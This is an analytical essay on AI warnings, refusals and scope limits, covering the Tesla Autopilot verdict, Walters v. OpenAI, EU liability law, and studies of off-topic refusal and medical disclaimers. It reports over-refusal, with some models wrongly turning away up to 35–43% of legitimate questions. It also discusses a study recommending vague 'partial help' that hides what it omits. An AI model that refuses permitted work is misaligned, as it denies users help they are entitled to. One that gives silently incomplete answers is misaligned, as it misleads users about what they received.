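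Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people who were told where a system tended to fail got better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Knowing where a system is unreliable lets users distrust it there without distrusting it everywhere.

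### When a model states its own uncertainty

A model can also vary its wording with its confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply. People relied on about 90% of replies that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain". When a reply began by expressing doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on plain replies, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, almost exactly as often as on the certain ones.

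In a second experiment, new participants saw full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the answer. When the wording matched the answers' accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers stated with certainty during the first 20 rounds, and made the right choice only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, even though the wording was accurate again. A group that had seen five correct answers stated with doubt recovered to 98%. False confidence did more lasting damage than false doubt, the reverse of the result for the students with the gauge, for whom false alarms did more damage than silence. An important difference is that the students could check the gauge themselves, while hardly anyone knew the capital cities.

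These results depend on the model's wording closely matching its accuracy. When the match is looser, hedging often makes people more cautious about all of the model's answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving their accuracy.

The way a system displays uncertainty can discourage people from checking its answers. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the uncertainty of the relations in an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks. Some of them may have assumed the marks meant that someone had already checked the answer, in which case the warning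 gave them false assurance.

Sources make an answer easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues found that they were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. But sources have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support.

### How users react to refusals

A refusal can change what users think of a model even when it protects them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot responses each, for 3,840 ratings in all. Each participant received a request and a motive for making it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The researchers had prepared five kinds of response:

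- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- partial help, which was general and left out anything the user could act on
- full help.

People liked full help best. Of the other four responses, they preferred partial help, which drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. A refusal with a reason came between the two. People's assigned motives made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended mostly on whether the response matched what they had expected.

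Zheng and colleagues recommend partial help as a way to keep users safe without driving them away. The partial help in their experiment was deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. They describe it as giving an illusion of compliance, yet it received higher transparency ratings than a flat refusal. Users may think such an answer is complete and act on it, when a flat refusal would have let them know to look elsewhere. It might be better to give the same general information and state what is left out, but the experiment did not test this.

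The experiment also can't show whether any of the responses led to better decisions, because participants were playing a role and only rated what they read. People don't always rely more correctly on a system they like more. Blanchard and colleagues review a study of car shopping in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. All three changes that Bo and colleagues tested, including the disclaimer that may have improved people's choices, made the advice seem less helpful.

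This matters for building language models because companies train them partly on people's preferences. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, which other researchers had built from people's ratings. On average, it gave 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to those that expressed certainty and −1.86 to those that expressed doubt. Training a model to raise that score would teach it to leave out the caveats that participants in the capital-cities experiment had used well. A company can guard against this by showing users a mix of right and wrong answers, as Bo and colleagues did, and counting how often they follow each kind.

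## Liability: whether a warning discharges the maker's duty

A disclaimer that does little for users may still protect the company in court. The company can argue that it stated the limit and the user ignored it, so the user should pay for the damage. American courts accept this argument only in some cases, and it is harder to make under European law.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

Most American states apply strict liability to products, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. A design defect is a danger in the plan of the product, so every unit has it. In a failure-to-warn claim, the defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger. These are separate claims, and a maker that gives excellent warnings can still be liable for a defective design.

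Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee, including misuse. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

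Like the inequality for choosing between a block and a warning, the risk-utility test compares the harm that would remain despite a warning with the drawbacks of the safer design.

Legal opinion on whether a warning can replace a safer design has changed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. A comment in its Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective. The Institute abandoned that position in its 1998 Restatement (Third) on products liability, because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or unmotivated to comply. Under the newer rule, a maker generally has to design a risk out of a product if it can reasonably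 do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. When no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

In one of the Institute's examples, a worker loses his balance on the back step of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't prevent a worker from slipping.

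### The crash near Key Largo

The most important test of these rules for automated driving is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no median and little lighting. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", but the software let him use it on Card Sound Road.

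On roads of this kind, the car's cruise control would not go above 45 mph by itself. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

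In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A lockout lasted for the rest of the drive, but the software treated shifting into park as the end of a drive. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already triggered one lockout and was one chime away from another.

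### What the judge left to the jury

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case without a trial. On 26 June 2025 she dismissed two lesser claims, for a manufacturing defect and for negligent misrepresentation, and sent the claims about design and warnings to the jury. Her ruling did not establish that Autopilot was defective, because at that stage a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find for the people suing.

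Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design was unreasonably dangerous because it let untrained drivers use the system outside its operational design domain, and that Tesla's monitoring did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla answered that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads and that the safety board had recommended such limits in 2017.

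Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to show, because their own experts conceded that a location limit would not have stopped McGee from accelerating and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But an injury can have several legal causes, and a defect need only be a substantial cause. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and Bloom concluded that a jury could reasonably infer that he would have paid more attention without it.

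Bloom's analysis of the warnings is the most useful part for designers. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision was obvious, and Tesla's publicity had made it less so. In one commercial, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

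The car had told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom found these messages "more akin to instructions than warnings", because they did not mention that ignoring them could kill someone. The manual did mention death and injury, and its wording appeared clear, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, that would usually end a failure-to-warn claim, since better wording would not have helped a user who never read it. The claim can survive if the maker is to blame for the user not reading the warning. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the manual, which drivers had to find on the touchscreen, was hard to access, so Bloom left that question to the jury too.

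To protect the maker from liability, a warning has to meet some of the same conditions that make warnings effective. It has to state both the instruction and the consequence of ignoring it, where the user will see them.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed its share of the compensation and all of the punitive damages.

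| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

The result depended heavily on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame would have collected nothing. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla at all. The same design can therefore cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on whether the car hits a bystander. The law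 gives makers the strongest reason to enforce limits where other people are at risk, which is also where the moral case for enforcement is strongest.

The verdict is weaker evidence about location limits than the size of the award suggests. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot lacked a location limit, proper warnings, and adequate monitoring and emergency braking. The jury also heard about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car. Any of this may have influenced the punitive award. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

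Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's supporters filed several briefs on 9 July 2026. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argued that the verdict turns manufacturers into insurers against their customers' recklessness. Florida law judges a product by the technology of the time it was made, and location limits were not customary in 2019. When Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, it said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance at the time and only one, a Cadillac, had a location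 limit. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different kind of product because it was designed for hands-free driving.

Those figures are good evidence of what consumers expected, since few can have expected a limit that almost no car had, but they are weaker evidence of what was reasonable. The Cadillac showed that a location limit was feasible, and Tesla's 45 mph cap shows that the Model S could already distinguish a highway from a country road. American courts have also long held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although tugs did not generally carry them.

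The Chamber also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in time. That is a strong defense against the claim about emergency braking, especially as McGee was pressing the accelerator. But it doesn't address the claims about location and monitoring, because those concern why he wasn't watching the road.

Tesla's best argument on those claims is about causation. McGee drove this road every week and had braked for the same stop sign himself dozens of times. Tesla also argued that he was in control because his hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. His hands were on the wheel, but he was looking at the floor, which mainly shows how little a wheel sensor can detect about attention. Nobody can know what McGee would have done with Autopilot off, and the appeal may depend on how much uncertainty the judges think a jury may resolve.

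The Chamber's most general objection is that this kind of liability discourages innovation. The plaintiffs claimed that the car needed a location limit because it had Autopilot, so Tesla might have owed less if it had offered no driver assistance. The reply is that a car without Autopilot would not have encouraged McGee to look away. A maker whose feature adds a danger has to deal with that danger, even if the feature also prevents some crashes.

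Still, the objection identifies a real problem. A company pays for crashes that its feature causes and receives nothing for those it prevents, so heavy damages could keep a feature off the market even if it saves lives overall. The size of that problem depends on the drawbacks of the missing safeguard. The Chamber gives automatic braking as an example of a safety trade-off, since it can react to hazards that aren't there, but gives no such example for a location limit. Tesla argued that such a limit would have kept drivers from using a helpful feature on more roads, but that assumes Autopilot made driving safer on roads where the manual prohibited its use.

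The Chamber argued that requiring makers to warn of obvious risks would lead consumers to ignore all warnings, and research on habituation supports this. But if more warnings don't work, that is a reason to change the design, which the Chamber also opposed.

The punitive damages are the part of the judgment most likely to shrink. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that they are improper when a maker has followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and when somebody else was mainly at fault. It relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. A warning can therefore protect a company from punitive damages even when the company still has to pay compensation.

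Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla's supporters apply the cap to Tesla's share of the compensation, which gives a limit of about $128 million. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million and leaves the award unchanged. Michigan Public (2025) reported a similar dispute over the two sides' pretrial agreement.

### A case the warning helped to win

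In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a warning worked much better as a defence. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he gave it, but later produced a summary. According to the summary, the group was accusing a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

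A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for several independent reasons. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the document, so the judge found that a reasonable person in his position would not have believed the summary. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge held that releasing a model that sometimes errs is not negligent in itself, since such a rule would amount to strict liability. Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

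Like Benavides, Walters was a third party who never saw the warning. The two cases came out differently mainly because the harm reaches the victim differently. A false accusation damages someone's reputation only if a reader believes it, so a warning that makes the reader doubt it protects the person accused. A car can injure a bystander whatever its driver believes, so a warning to the driver protects the bystander only if the driver then acts differently, and McGee did not.

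| | *Benavides* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A bystander | A public figure, who has to meet a higher standard of proof |
| Harm | A death and a severe injury | None that he could show |
| Was the user misled? | He testified that he expected the car to avoid crashes | No, he checked and found the claim was false |
| Did the maker have to be at fault? | No, except for punitive damages | Yes |

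*Walters* is a narrow precedent for disclaimers because Riehl, a journalist, knew that ChatGPT made things up and had other sources to compare it with. A harder case would involve readers who believed the false statement and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleged this in a 2025 lawsuit against Google, claiming that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summary wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would help the defence less in such a case, because it doesn't identify which statement to doubt.

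### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets the order in which providers must address risks from the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people for credit or screen job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add suitable controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give the organization using the system the information it needs and, where appropriate, training. The risks it must consider include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. EU rules for machinery and medical devices already used much the same order.

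A provider that can feasibly build in a limit therefore can't go straight to a warning. But the order does not always require a hard limit, because a block that produces many false stops creates its own risks, which the provider would also have to take into account.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other safety laws. Cars have their own approval rules, so the order of measures doesn't bind Tesla directly. It usually doesn't bind makers of ordinary chatbots either, because those chatbots are usually not high-risk.

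The new Product Liability Directive covers far more. It applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

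The Directive would also have changed the damages in a case like *Benavides*. When a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and has to recover the third party's share itself. Tesla would have been liable for all the compensation instead of 33%, though the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. A court can still reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, so an inattentive driver who sued over their own injuries might get less or nothing.

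A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of use. If it has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will presume that the product was defective. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider that relied on a warning where it could have built in a limit may face that presumption. The Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not harm to reputation, so someone in Walters's position would have to rely on national defamation law.

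### Does enforcing a limit make a company responsible for what it allows?

Some companies fear that if they block certain uses, courts will hold them responsible for every use they let through. American law once worked this way for online services. In 1991 a court dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts because it screened them. A service could therefore reduce its liability by not screening. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law protects services that carry other people's content, so it does not protect a carmaker.

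*Benavides* gives the fear some support. Tesla's lockouts created a record that McGee was misusing Autopilot, and the plaintiffs used it to argue that Tesla knew about the misuse and did too little to stop it. A company with no monitoring would have had no such record. But the plaintiffs objected that the lockouts were too easy to clear and that Tesla didn't limit where Autopilot could be used. Their expert wanted Tesla to disable automated steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Leaving the choice of road to the driver didn't protect Tesla either.

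A hard limit takes away one of the maker's defences. Ford allowed hands-free driving on the highways where crashes involving two of its cars killed three people, so it could not plausibly argue that the drivers had chosen an unsuitable road. It could still argue that they were not watching the road. But the limit also prevents hands-free crashes on the roads Ford excluded, so the company never has to defend those cases. Whether the limit reduces liability overall depends on how many crashes would otherwise happen on the excluded roads, but a limit that works will usually remove more liability than it creates. The maker faces a greater legal risk from a limit that records misuse and then lets it continue.

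### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people hold the nearest human responsible, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation survives. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

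A warning can help create a moral crumple zone if it assigns users a task they can't perform. Tesla's manual told drivers that cruise control could cancel "unexpectedly at any time for unforeseen reasons" and that they should always be ready to act. Such a warning makes drivers answerable for nearly any failure without helping them predict one. About 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. The car covered about 150 feet in that time, too short a distance for even an attentive driver to read the alert and stop.

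McGee fits Elish's idea poorly, however, because he had plenty of control until he reached for the phone. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, he knew that the car would not stop for signs, and he admitted that nothing had prevented him from braking. The jury reasonably assigned him most of the blame but still held Tesla partly liable.

The idea fits better when the user lacks the information or the time to act. Even a driver who had studied Ford's manual would have found no specific warning that cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed. A court or an investigator can check for this by asking what the user could have done after the warning, and whether an ordinary person would have managed it. If the user could have done nothing, the warning only shifted the blame to them.

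## Language models asked for work outside their intended scope

A driver can look up which roads suit hands-free driving, but nobody can write a comparable list of tasks for a general language model. It produces an answer to almost anything a user types, and a poor answer often reads as smoothly as a good one. Several sources define its scope, and they sometimes conflict. Training determines what the model does well and what it refuses. A company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message, which may restrict it to questions about bank accounts, for example. Terms of use prohibit further uses but don't prevent them, just as Tesla's manual specifies road types without restricting the car to them.

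None of these shows where the model works well, which can vary even within a topic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health, as saying that chatbots struggle when information is scarce. If he is right, the same model might assess a rash well from a full history and badly from a one-line description, and no list of permitted topics would separate the two cases.

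### Harmful, unreliable and off-purpose requests

A model may refuse a request because the answer could hurt someone, because the model is unreliable on the subject, or because the request has nothing to do with the product. Only the last of these is a scope refusal, whether or not the request is also harmful. A bank's assistant that won't explain how to empty a stranger's account is refusing because of the harm. If it won't recommend a skin cream, that is a scope refusal, even if the underlying model could have answered well. It might also refuse an obscure question about tax on savings because the model could get the answer wrong, even though the question is within the assistant's purpose.

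A warning to the user does little to protect other people from harm. When the model is merely unreliable, the user may still want its best guess, provided they know it is a guess, and a block would withhold it. A scope refusal is usually only a small inconvenience to the user, because the bank is just declining to help and the user can open a general chatbot in seconds. The wording of the refusal still matters, because customers who learn that the assistant handles only accounts will look elsewhere, while those who get the kind of refusal that models give to dangerous requests may conclude that they shouldn't have asked.

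### Ways to narrow a model

Researchers at IBM compared several ways of enforcing scope. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, worked mainly with small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wanted each model to keep doing certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and to refuse everything else. These were the main methods:

- **Instructions.** The system prompt named the permitted tasks and supplied a sentence for refusing the rest.
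- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples taught the model to do the permitted tasks and to answer anything irrelevant with "I cannot answer that."
- **Preference training.** The model trained on pairs of responses, one marked as better. For irrelevant requests, the refusal was the better one.
- **Circuit breakers.** Training left the model's internal representations of relevant requests roughly as they were but pushed those of irrelevant requests away from their original position, which disrupts the model's attempt to answer.
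- **A probe.** A small separate network read the model's internal state and decided whether to accept the request.

The other methods also used the instructions. In one test, a Mistral model had to keep performing six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and writing stories. For most methods, training included examples of irrelevant requests, but only from mathematics and programming. Yunis and colleagues also tested kinds of request that were absent from training, such as asking for a recipe.

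| Method | Relevant requests wrongly refused | Maths and programming refused | Unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Instructions alone failed to catch more than half of the unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning caught even fewer, although it almost never turned away relevant work. The model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming and little else. Fine-tuning became the best method when the researchers trained on a wide variety of irrelevant requests, which a company can collect fairly easily. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

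The probe caught more unfamiliar requests than any other method, but it also wrongly refused more relevant ones. In a second test, where the permitted tasks were mathematics and programming, it still caught 93% of unfamiliar requests and wrongly refused only 4% of relevant ones. Circuit breakers wrongly refused relevant requests at the same rate as instructions alone in both tests, so the instructions probably caused those errors. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, and Yunis and colleagues advise most companies to start with fine-tuning or a probe. The results varied a lot between tasks, and much larger models may follow instructions better.

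### How well larger models keep to their instructions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models and six closed ones, both small and large. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one that scheduled medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not handle and gave it a fallback reply for everything else. The researchers asked each assistant 50 relevant questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The table shows some of the English results.

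| Model | Relevant questions wrongly refused | Off-topic questions wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |

Companies have since released stronger models, so the table shows how much models can differ but not how current ones behave. The best models in the table followed their instructions far more reliably than IBM's small ones had. Most models answered many more off-topic questions when the researchers reworded them to look relevant, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did not.

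Lei and colleagues combine two kinds of error, refusing proper questions and answering off-topic ones, into one score, on which GPT-4o mini gets 77 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 60. A bank might still reasonably prefer Haiku. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are off topic and undisguised. GPT-4o mini would turn away about 335 customers with proper questions and answer one off-topic question, while Haiku would turn away about one such customer and answer 46 off-topic questions. Answering those 46 would do the bank very little harm if they were about history or chemistry, but more if they were about which shares to buy. A company therefore has to decide which off-topic answers would hurt it before it chooses a model.

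Lei and colleagues treat any off-topic answer as a sign that the company has lost control of its assistant. They cite the Air Canada case, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about bereavement fares. But the chatbot was meant to answer questions about fares, so even a perfect scope limit would have let that question through. The airline needed its chatbot to give a more accurate answer or a warning.

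Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each user message for the model to go back to its system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 wrongly answered only 1.6% of off-topic questions, down from 30.3%, and wrongly refused 1.7% of relevant ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of relevant questions, up from 3%. The researchers conclude that such methods strengthen refusals "without materially compromising helpfulness", which is true for Llama but not for Flash-Lite.

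Letting a model reason before it answered also had uneven effects. It raised the share of off-topic questions that one Qwen model wrongly answered from 3% to 62%, but lowered that share from 18% to under 1% for another Qwen model of similar size. Google's Gemma 3 (27B) refused 94% of off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. A company therefore has to test a scope limit on the exact model, settings and languages it will use.

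### Medical advice against instructions

Scope matters more when the subject is health. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Under its guidance, a program is a device if it gives doctors a specific instruction about diagnosis or treatment, or if it supports decisions in an emergency, when they have no time to check the information. A program that gives doctors general information they can check for themselves is not a device.

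In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tried to keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 from producing output like that of a regulated medical device. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that it lacked FDA authorization, and that it must not issue specific directives, especially in urgent cases. They then described five emergencies to each model, including a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, five times each.

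GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every emergency and Llama-3 in 52% of them. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. Both models complied in their final answers to questions about preventive care, but in a few of these answers Llama-3 first displayed forbidden advice and then replaced it with an apology, presumably because a separate filter checked the text.

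Whether a stricter limit would have been better depends on the advice and on who receives it. For the overdose, GPT-4's advice was to call emergency services, start CPR and give naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. If a limit kept that advice from a bystander, the person who overdosed could die. But Llama-3's advice for a stroke included clot-dissolving drugs, which only a trained clinician should give.

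Weissman and colleagues' table lists Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose and a severe allergic reaction, which aspirin does not treat, and for a stroke, where it could worsen any bleeding in the brain. These examples make it hard to accept their judgment that all the advice was clinically appropriate. The instructions had failed to stop the advice, whether it was good or bad.

In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman suggests that regulators could set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. That would help with the clot-dissolving drugs, but a model usually can't verify which of the two the user is. He also suggests better methods of keeping a model to its approved use, or a new kind of authorization for general medical support. Such an authorization would avoid the problem of scope, though he doubts that anyone yet knows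 how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

### The disappearing disclaimer

If a company can't reliably block medical advice, or doesn't want to, it can warn the user. A disclaimer may also help the company avoid regulation. Weissman and colleagues write that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers state that the models are not intended for medical advice. The disclaimer thus defines the intended use, even when a different use is easy to foresee.

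Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that medical disclaimers had almost vanished from the newest models' answers. In early 2025, they asked 17 language models 500 health questions based on common internet searches, repeating each question three times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

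The decline was less steady than those averages suggest. Among the nine models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer 57.2% of the time. Without it, the average for that year would have been about 1%, so most companies had already dropped disclaimers by then. Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, gave disclaimers on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, and the average across all four is roughly 10%.

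How often models appear to warn users depends on what counts as a warning. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both. In July 2025, four models each answered 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Grok 3 had given no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but in this one 89% of its answers told patients to see a professional, without making that conditional on their symptoms getting worse.

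#### Lost protection or less clutter

Critics see the decline in disclaimers as a loss of protection. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* (O'Donnell), Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at MIT, argues that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so use the product more. He has found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (Gregory) reports the Guardian's finding that Google's AI summaries showed no disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. Pataranutaporn criticized this too, saying that a disclaimer at that point interrupts automatic trust.

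The other interpretation is that companies removed disclaimers that people had stopped reading, while the answers got better. Sharma and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on medical images gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This fits this interpretation, but newer models tend to be both more accurate and less cautious, so accuracy may not be the reason. Higher average accuracy also doesn't help the person who gets one of the remaining wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the disclaimers had disappeared, because the companies don't publish how they train this behavior.

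The old disclaimers did not reliably appear where wrong answers were most dangerous, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented eye emergencies, reports almost no correlation for DeepSeek R1 between how often a case drew a disclaimer and how often the answers were potentially harmful, so a reader could not have used the disclaimers to tell which of those answers to doubt.

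Referrals did better in Reis and colleagues' study, in which a doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of each question. Only 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions lacked a clear instruction to see a professional. Of the 308 answers to the least urgent questions, 15 (about 5%) included an instruction to seek help urgently. An urgent referral therefore gave patients information about how urgent their question was, and it also named an action, as a good warning should.

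Patients could learn much less from an ordinary referral, because the models also added one to most answers about minor complaints. Patients who always follow these referrals may take appointments that others need. The study is limited because GPT-4o classified most of the answers, including its own, and nobody checked whether the medical advice was correct.

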